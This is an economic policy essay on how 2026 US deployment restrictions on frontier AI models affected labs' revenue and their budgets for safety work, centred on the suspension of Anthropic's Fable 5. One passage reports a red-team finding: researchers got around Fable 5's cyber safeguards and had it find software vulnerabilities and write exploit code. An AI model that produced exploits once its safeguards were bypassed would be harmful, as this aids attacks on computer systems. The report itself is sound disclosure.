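# How government deployment restrictions affect frontier labs' ability to fund safety work

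## Deployment restrictions, safety work and the links between them

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to those models, and the income helps pay for their research, including research on keeping the models from causing serious harm. A deployment restriction is a government act that delays, narrows or forbids the release or sale of an AI model. In 2026 the US government began to hold back some new models, mainly out of concern that hackers would use them to attack computer networks. Officials impose such restrictions for safety or security, but the restrictions also affect the income that helps fund safety research, and so may leave labs with less to spend on it.

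Deployment restrictions could reduce or increase a lab's spending on safety work, depending largely on the kind of restriction. Lost sales leave a lab with less money, and its safety teams draw on the same budget as its other teams. But investors may cover the loss, managers may spare the safety teams from cuts, and a lab that must make its model safer before release has a commercial reason to spend more on safety work.

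### What each kind of restriction does to sales

A review period delays a model's first sale, and the income lost depends partly on whether the model's successor is delayed too. For example, a model might earn its income over six months, until a successor replaces it. If the successor arrives on its original date, a 30-day review removes about a sixth of the selling time. If the successor is also delayed by 30 days, the model still sells for six months. During the delay, customers keep paying for the lab's older models, so the lab loses the difference between what the new model would have earned and what the older ones bring in. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that companies that rely on frontier models may also have to wait for new capabilities.

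When a government restricts a model to approved customers, the lab can sell to those customers at once but must wait to sell to others. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that there were roughly 20. How much income a lab loses depends on which customers are approved. A few large companies can buy a great deal of access, while rural hospitals and local utilities may buy little. When labs chose their own early users, they often included major business customers, as CNBC noted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A lab can therefore lose income when officials choose the customers instead, even if the number of customers stays the same.

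A ban on foreign users can also cut a lab's domestic sales if the lab can't tell which users are foreign. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), such a ban led Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users in June 2026 because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. With better identity checks, the same ban would cost the lab less revenue.

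A lab excluded from government purchasing can still sell its model to other customers. In July 2025, CIO Dive reported, the Trump administration stopped federal agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias". Trump later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. An excluded lab directly loses the value of its government contracts, and the exclusion may also scare off private customers.

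An outright ban on deployment leaves the lab with the cost of building a model and no income from selling it. The lab may still be able to use the model in its own research, which has some value but brings in no immediate income.

### Restrictions that safety work can lift

A release gate is a restriction under which a lab may release a model only after approval, or only to approved users. Some gates open when the lab makes its model safer, so spending on safety work helps the lab regain sales. The June controls on Anthropic's two models worked roughly this way, although on their face they concerned nationality. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned to the market.

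Other restrictions reduce a lab's income without giving it any added reason to spend what remains on safety. A fixed-length review delays a careful lab as long as a careless one, and more testing doesn't help a lab sell to customers barred because of their nationality. O'Brien reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk for raising ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. A lab in that position could spend any amount on safety research without winning back the contracts, and dropping its objections might work better.

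Many cases fall between the two, because the lab and the government may disagree about what counts as safe. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Fable 5's safeguards had a grave flaw that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, all of which the government already knew about. If Anthropic was right, the work that got the controls lifted may have allowed it to sell the model but added very little protection.

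A deployment restriction is harder to plan for when its standard is secret, because labs can't work out what meeting it would cost. The US standard rests on a classified test, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 27 other organizations signed, objected that the government had shared its framework only with the largest companies. If so, smaller labs and those that publish their models openly would have to guess the cost.

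### The rules in December 2026

The central US document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because this decision depends on a model's capabilities, a lab cannot avoid this designation by adding safeguards. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

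Under the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a review before public release, but the order sets no length for the partner stage, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than 30 days.

The framework is not legally binding. Section 3(c) of the order rules out any reading that would authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. The text was still secret on October 13, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models the framework covers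 among the things outsiders did not know.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Export control law partly supports that claim, because the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein thinks such a letter was probably the basis for the June bar on foreign users, the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model. He also doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export. Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). Still, labs that consider declining a voluntary review have seen how quickly the government can impose a compulsory order.

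The arrangements of July 2026 concern who gets early access to new models. On July 14 the White House and three departments launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse through which government and industry find and repair software flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treated it as separate from the vetting framework, which comes from a different section of the order. But one anonymous source told CNBC that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies can use new models, and another said that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The government has published no rule that settles the matter. If the sources are right, drawing up a list of approved customers has become a routine stage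 in releasing the strongest models; if not, labs can still sell to whomever they like.

On September 29, 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed its four layers. Each company should have:

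- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that oversees the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The economist Li Gan observed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that it carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI. It also delays no releases, so it is not a deployment restriction. If the companies keep their word, they will spend money on safety work without losing any sales to the accord.

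Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants binding law, and wrote in June 2026 that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he proposed legislation that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to a lab's use of the model in its own research, so the lab might go on selling the model throughout. This would delay the next product but leave income from the current one largely unaffected.

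State and European laws add relatively little delay. New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, as Pillsbury (2026) noted, and a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but they don't need government approval to release one. The European Union's AI Act doesn't require advance approval for general-purpose models either. Of these rules, Article 93 of the Act comes closest to a standing legal power to take a frontier model off the market on safety grounds. It allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. Under the Act's timetable, this power began on August 2, 2026.

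### Safety work and the safety tax

Safety work is research, testing, monitoring and safeguards meant to prevent a model from causing serious harm. Researchers look for training methods that make a model behave as its developers intend, and for ways to detect when it does not. Testers try to provoke dangerous behavior before release. After release, developers monitor for misuse and use filters to block certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack.

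All of this takes staff, and much of it takes compute, the computing power that a lab owns or rents. Gan divides a lab's compute among three uses, with shares that add up to one:

i + x + s = 1

Here i is the share of a lab's chips that serves customers, x the share for capability research (research meant to make models more powerful) and s the share for safety research. A lab that gives more chips to one use must take them from the others. If customers cannot buy a model, i may fall, and the lab then has to decide how to use the freed chips.

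In real accounts, safety spending is hard to separate from the cost of serving customers. A filter that screens every customer's request runs on the same chips that serve customers, and its cost rises and falls with use. When a government holds a model back, the lab saves that money, so its safety spending drops even though it has not cut any safety program. Spending on long-term research is not tied to sales in this way. Two labs can also report very different safety spending because only one of them counts its filters.

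The safety tax is the speed, performance or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. An extra month of testing delays the release, and a filter that also blocks harmless requests reduces performance and may lose customers. A safety budget includes only the money spent on salaries and chips, so the tax can be much larger than the budget. Without a release gate, a lab compares the tax with the market advantage of a less careful version. If a gate keeps the unsafe version off the market, the lab compares the tax with all the income from the model.

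### An identity for safety spending

A simple piece of accounting separates the ways in which a restriction can affect safety spending:

safety spending = total budget × safety share + outside funding

The total budget is everything the lab spends in a period. The safety share is the fraction of that budget spent on safety work. Outside funding is money that governments or charities provide for safety work and that is not already included in the lab's budget. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict safety funding by itself, but any prediction has to account for these three quantities.

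A lab with a budget of $10 billion, a safety share of 5 percent and no outside funding spends $500 million on safety. If a restriction cuts the budget by a fifth, to $8 billion, and the share stays the same, safety spending falls to $400 million. To get back to $500 million, the lab would have to raise the share by a quarter, to 6.25 percent. If it raises the share by less than that, it can truthfully report a growing safety share while spending less on safety than before.

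The budget comes from revenue and capital, which here means money from investors, lenders or the lab's own reserves. Each open question concerns a particular term.

| Term | What one would need to know |
|---|---|
| Total budget: revenue | How much income a restriction removes, and how much of it goes to unrestricted rivals |
| Total budget: capital | Whether the lab can raise enough money, cheaply enough, to replace lost income |
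| Total budget: the link to research | How closely research spending follows revenue, which studies of drug companies have measured |
| Safety share | How a lab sets it, whether competition pushes it down, and where compute goes when a model cannot be sold |
| Outside funding | Whether public money makes up a shortfall, or leads labs to spend less of their own |

The identity also holds when measured in chips or staff, provided every term uses the same unit. A lab with unsold computing power could give safety work a larger share of its compute while giving it the same share of its money.

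However, it describes only one lab. Customers who leave a restricted lab for a rival add to the rival's budget, so the effect on industry-wide safety spending depends on the share of its budget that the rival spends on safety.

The identity also does not measure safety achieved, since the same sum can buy more protection or less. Rozenshtein notes that an export control on a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would apply to the lab's employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. It could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Their salaries would still count as safety spending even though they could not work on the fix.

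## How much revenue a restriction costs

The clearest evidence on lost revenue comes from June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market for more than two weeks. The loss has to be estimated, which is possible because Anthropic had to disclose its quarterly revenue when it applied to sell shares to the public that autumn.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

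Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic sold it to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners who use it to defend computer systems. There were about 50 of these partners, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

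On June 12, Anthropic received the Commerce Department directive that barred foreign users, both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. That day, the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. Its older models stayed on sale.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5, which had far more potential buyers, stayed off the market. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

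The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and customers got the model back a day later. Those who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. Press accounts of how long the controls lasted range from two weeks, in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, to roughly three, in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

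Anthropic and the government disagree about the reason for the directive, which Anthropic called a misunderstanding. According to Anthropic, officials acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit.

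A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying its "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks similarly charged that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw. Officials may have overrated a small flaw and also disliked how the company responded to it.

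Why officials acted affects how to forecast a lab's revenue. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. If that's right, and a narrow bypass is enough to trigger a suspension, every lab runs the same risk. If officials instead acted because they distrusted Anthropic, the risk is mostly Anthropic's.

Anthropic trained a new filter to get the controls lifted, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Some of the cost of the controls therefore continued after July 1, because the product customers got back was slightly less useful.

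### The limit on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began its preview for approved customers on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, ending the limit after 13 days.

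OpenAI might have spent some of those days testing anyway. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of the preview that people would spend two more weeks looking for weaknesses in the model before launch. If OpenAI would have done that testing without the government's request, the request cost it little revenue. But OpenAI also said that a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch a model, which suggests it would have sold GPT-5.6 more widely from the start.

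A late launch probably does less damage than a withdrawal. OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6, but some of Anthropic's customers had spent three days moving work to Fable 5 and then had to move it back.

### A formula for the loss

A simple formula gives the approximate size of the loss:

loss = R × d × f

Here R is the lab's revenue per day, d is the number of days the restriction lasts, and f is the fraction of the lab's revenue that only the restricted model would have earned.

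According to Sureka's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic reported an annual run rate of $47 billion in May 2026. A run rate is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Dividing it by 365 gives an R of about $129 million a day. Anthropic's actual revenue from April to June averaged $127 million a day, so the estimate is reasonable, though probably a little low for June because sales were rising quickly. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts the July run rate above $65 billion, or $178 million a day. It also cites investor analysis that Anthropic counts some sales through cloud companies at the full price the customer pays, including the cloud company's cut. If so, losing those sales would cost Anthropic less than the revenue it reports from them.

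The fraction f is much harder to estimate. It is smaller than the restricted model's share of sales, because customers can fall back on older models, in this case Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use, so Anthropic loses their money only if they cancel. Businesses that pay by the amount of text processed may spend less on an older, cheaper model. Others may wait. For example, a company that wants Fable 5 to rewrite an old program can start in July instead of June, and Anthropic then earns the money a few weeks late.

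These effects can be written as

f = m × (1 − k)

where m is the share of the lab's revenue that the model would have brought in, and k is the part of that money the lab receives anyway, through older models or later purchases. Suppose that Fable 5 would have earned 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and that Anthropic kept 60 percent of that money. Then f is 0.25 × 0.4, or 10 percent. These numbers are assumptions. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time to show what m would have been.

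With a run rate of $47 billion, 18 days and an f of 10 percent, the loss is

$128.8 million × 18 × 0.10 ≈ $232 million

or about $0.23 billion. That is half a percent of a year's revenue at the May rate. At the July rate the same suspension would cost about $0.32 billion. The table shows how the estimate changes with f and with the length of the restriction.

| Length of restriction | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 20% | f = 30% |
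|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $0.12 billion | $0.23 billion | $0.46 billion | $0.70 billion |
| 30 days | $0.19 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.77 billion | $1.16 billion |
| 90 days | $0.58 billion | $1.16 billion | $2.32 billion | $3.48 billion |

Even if Anthropic had sold nothing for 18 days, it would have lost about $2.3 billion. After the suspension, the cloud analyst David Linthicum suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to launch its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). For a lab of Anthropic's size in May, with an f of 10 percent, a restriction would have to last 78 days to cost even $1 billion.

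The effect on safety work would be smaller still if the lab spread the loss evenly across its budget. A lab that spends 5 percent of its budget on safety work would spend about $12 million less on it if the total budget fell by $232 million.

The table gives every day equal weight, but a model's sales usually start low while customers test it, grow as they adopt it, and fall when a better model appears. Suppose a suspension makes every customer adopt a model 18 days late, but its successor still arrives on the original date. The lab then loses the equivalent of the model's last 18 days of sales before replacement, when it has many users, rather than its first 18. The right value of f is therefore the one for a mature product, which may be well above the value in launch week.

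A long delay can also raise f. Customers may be content with the lab's older models for the first few weeks, but after 90 days rivals may have released better ones, and customers who would have waited two weeks may have signed contracts elsewhere. The bottom row of the table could therefore be too low. However, a lab that knows a 90-day review is coming can plan for it, for instance by submitting the model earlier. Anthropic had no such warning in June.

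The same method gives a rough figure for OpenAI. If 10 percent of OpenAI's revenue would have come from GPT-5.6 and could not have come from older models, a 13-day limit would cost the company about 0.36 percent of a year's revenue, minus whatever the approved customers paid.

### The Pentagon designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put more of its revenue at risk, at least by the company's estimates. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. They also ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated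 to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The formula above doesn't fit this case well because no model left the market and the order had no end date. The loss depends on which customers leave and whether they come back.

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the losses that Anthropic's executives estimated in the lawsuit the company filed in March. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Rao said hundreds of millions were at risk from Defense Department work alone, and expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and others who depend on the department. Thiyagu Ramasamy,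 the head of public sector sales, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Pentagon contracts.

The restriction had already hurt Anthropic's business with private customers, according to Paul Smith, its chief commercial officer. One partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which cut Anthropic's expected sales by more than $100 million. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million had run into trouble. One customer paused a $15 million contract and another halved a $10 million one. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

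These figures better support a loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars than one in the billions. The specific items add up to about $450 million, but that sum mixes yearly revenue with the full value of deals, some of which Anthropic may still have won. Rao's larger number depends on a judgment about how many other customers would interpret the ban as broadly as possible. The executives also had a reason to stress the harm, because they were asking a court to stop it.

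Court orders may have prevented some of the feared losses. Judge Rita Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* stopped federal agencies from enforcing the February directive while the case went on. In August she ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech. But the Pentagon had already said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Roytburg reported, and a court victory would not oblige it to move them back.

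The litigation remains unsettled. Anthropic had filed two cases because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers, as Lawfare explained, and the second went to a federal appeals court in Washington. A panel there upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

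### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described both disputes in the prospectus for its public share offering. It wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to" the February and March actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company noted that the government had lifted the June export controls but warned that similar actions could follow. It said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome.

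The company also said that harm to its reputation from the Pentagon dispute could reduce sales, as customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A customer who insists on the right to leave if the government shuts off a model may keep paying the same amount for months, so this kind of loss can take a long time to appear in the accounts.

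Warnings like these are weak evidence that Anthropic lost money. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over undisclosed ones. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages and includes catastrophic risks to humanity.

### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's revenue grew about 47 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after growing about 144 percent the quarter before (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It rose from $11,555 million to $16,956 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The slowdown came straight after the suspension, but the timing alone doesn't show that the suspension caused it.

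The dates suggest that the controls did not directly slow third-quarter growth. All 18 days of the controls fell in the second quarter, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, the first day of the third. Lost sales in June lower second-quarter revenue, which makes third-quarter growth look faster. If the suspension cost $232 million, second-quarter revenue would have been about $11.8 billion without it, and third-quarter growth about 44 percent. Purchases that customers postponed from June to July would have raised third-quarter growth further.

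Second-quarter sales also held up. Anthropic had reportedly told investors to expect $10.9 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and it exceeded that by more than $600 million despite the suspension. Sales might have been higher with Fable 5 available throughout the quarter, but the result makes a collapse in June unlikely.

The suspension is also too small to explain the slowdown in growth. To grow by another 144 percent, Anthropic would have needed third-quarter revenue of about $28.2 billion, which is $11.3 billion more than it had. That shortfall is almost 50 times the estimated loss from the suspension. No company can keep growing at 144 percent a quarter for long, and some slowing was likely whatever the government did. The slowdown was milder in dollars, with quarterly revenue rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

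An indirect loss of revenue is harder to rule out. Customers who saw a model disappear overnight may have decided to buy from several labs, and some may have found that Fable 5 blocked too many ordinary coding requests after it returned. Any resulting loss would show up in the third quarter or later. It might be large, since a customer who leaves for good takes away far more revenue than one who waits 18 days.

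There are several other explanations for the slowdown. Anthropic said that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent. The price cuts therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown, but they may be a sign of stronger competition.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on the models. He argues that Anthropic's practical quality was worse for a time than that of OpenAI and others, that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. GPT-5.6 also went on general sale nine days into the quarter. Quartz (2026) reported a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the top version of GPT-5.6 used tokens, the units of text that customers pay for, 54 percent more efficiently on coding tasks. But the quality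 of Anthropic's models doesn't fully explain the change, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were already on sale in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. Their faults may have mattered only once customers had something better to switch to.

Mowshowitz also mentions Fable 5's data rules, under which Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic admitted in June that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", but it had adopted the policy as a safeguard before the government's directive. If the policy drove buyers away, the lost sales were a cost of Anthropic's own safety decision, and comparing revenue before and after June would wrongly attribute them to the restriction.

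Some people also say customers use AI less in the summer. Anthropic's revenue history doesn't show whether this is true, because revenue has grown twelvefold from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and growth that fast would hide an ordinary seasonal dip.

Enforcing its own rules could also reduce Anthropic's revenue. Customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least seven times the estimated cost of the suspension. Anthropic described tighter enforcement as a risk to future growth but did not say how much of this revenue it might lose.

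Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion in July, a period that includes the suspension. Its third-quarter revenue, annualized, was about $67 billion. If the two measures are comparable, sales grew fast through the suspension and then almost leveled off in August and September. That pattern suggests a better rival product or a summer lull more than a shock in June. But Anthropic may calculate its run rate differently from its reported revenue, and customers who decided in June to leave may have had contracts that ran until September.

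A single quarterly total cannot separate these causes, because they all occurred within the same few months. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI wouldn't help much, since the government restricted both labs in June. Monthly sales by customer would be more useful. Some organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, while other partners were still waiting at the end of the month, so Anthropic could check whether those that waited longer later spent less. It could also compare customers who had begun using Fable 5 before June 12 with similar customers who had not.

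## Whether labs can replace lost revenue with capital

A lab that loses sales can maintain its spending if it has savings, or if investors and lenders will provide more money. Anthropic lost roughly $0.23 billion from the June suspension, less than 0.2% of the $131 billion it had on hand that autumn. Losses would be harder to cover if a restriction lasted a year, or came when investors had lost confidence in AI.

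### Why lost revenue need not lower spending

Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller set out the basic argument in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (1958). In the simplest version, there are no taxes or bankruptcy costs, and investors know as much about a firm as its managers do. Under these conditions, a firm's value doesn't depend on whether it pays for its projects with shares, debt or past profits. It can fund every project that returns more than investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk, however little cash it has coming in.

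Suppose a lab wants to spend $1 billion on a training run that it expects to bring in $1.3 billion, and investors want $1.1 billion back for taking that risk. If a restriction eliminates the $1 billion in sales that would have funded the run, the lab can raise the money by selling new shares, because the run is still worth more than it costs. The lab's owners lose the value of those sales, but the run goes ahead.

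This argument applies only to projects that make money for investors. Some safety work does, such as the testing a lab must do before it can release a model. Long-term research that mostly benefits the public may not, in which case investors have no financial reason to replace its lost funding. The lab's owners fund such research by accepting lower profits, and they may be less willing to do so when a restriction has made them poorer. So even a perfect capital market would not fully protect safety work.

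A firm faces a financing constraint when it can't raise outside money cheaply enough to replace lost revenue, and research is unusually hard to finance from outside. Bronwyn Hall and Josh Lerner noted in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (2010) that half or more of research spending typically goes on the wages of scientists and engineers. Much of what that spending produces is knowledge in employees' heads, which a bank can't seize if the firm fails to repay a loan. Outsiders also struggle to judge whether a project is promising, and the firm may not want to explain it in detail because rivals could copy it. Investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones ask for a higher return on all of them.

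Frontier labs are a partial exception because they spend so much on compute. Chips and data centers can serve as collateral, although chips lose value quickly. A lab may therefore find it easier to borrow for a data center than for a team of safety researchers. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, Anthropic has a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Credit on those terms grows with the lab's computing power, so it might not be available to a lab that wanted to replace lost sales without adding compute.

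### Testing whether firms depend on their own cash

Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen proposed the standard test in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988). They estimated an equation of this form:

I/K = a + b × Q + c × (CF/K) + e

I is a firm's investment in a year, K is its stock of buildings and equipment, and CF is its cash flow, the money its business brings in. Q is the firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, a proxy for the quality of its investment opportunities. The term e covers everything else. In a perfect capital market, c, the coefficient on cash flow, should be zero because opportunities alone determine investment. If c is well above zero, firms with equally good opportunities invest more when they have more cash.

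The three economists studied 422 US manufacturers from 1970 to 1984 and grouped them by how much they paid in dividends, reasoning that a firm that keeps nearly all its profits probably finds outside money expensive. For the firms that paid the least, an extra dollar of cash flow went with about 46 cents more investment. For those that paid the most, it went with about 23 cents more.

Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales disputed this reading in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997). They read the annual reports of the 49 firms in the lowest-dividend group to see whether the firms had been short of money. In about 85 percent of cases, counting each firm once per year, the firm could have invested more. The firms with the easiest access to money also had the strongest link between cash flow and investment, the opposite of what the test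 assumes.

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen argued in 2000 that a firm with a lot of cash may still be financially constrained, since it may be saving because it expects outside money to be scarce. Anthropic's large reserves therefore don't show that it could easily raise more if it lost its sales. Its spending has risen along with its revenue, but that doesn't show that revenue limits its spending, because growing demand raises both.

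A deployment restriction makes the test even harder to apply. It reduces cash flow, but it may also make research less worthwhile, because the government could restrict the next model too. A lab that cut research after a restriction might have plenty of money but expect less profit from new models.

The closest evidence on research comes from *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), a study by James Brown, Fazzari and Petersen of listed US high-technology firms from 1990 to 2004. Research spending at young firms rose and fell with both cash flow and the money they raised by selling shares, but the study found no significant effect of either at mature firms. The effects for young firms were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in US research spending.

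Anthropic, founded in 2021 and listed in 2026, is young by any such standard, but most young firms in that study had far smaller cash reserves. Brown and Petersen found in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (2011) that young firms drew on their cash when the market for new shares collapsed after 2000. They estimate that this prevented about three quarters of the swing in research spending that the firms would otherwise have had between 1998 and 2002. Firms have good reason to protect research spending, because researchers who leave take knowledge with them and replacements take time to hire and train.

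### Anthropic's income, cash and commitments

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments give the most detailed public accounts of an independent frontier lab. The table below uses the quarterly and half-year totals that Rijo took from them. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter totals. Operating expenses include research and the cost of serving customers.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
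|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million came mainly from $5.0 billion spent on compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion in noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Compute rented at short notice costs much more than compute booked years ahead. Nolan reported that, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, the business made a profit of about 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent in the second quarter.

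Anthropic has used up very little of the money it raised from investors. Mowshowitz calculated from the October prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It raised much of the money in 2026, with $30 billion in February (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value*, 2026) and $65 billion more in May (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026).

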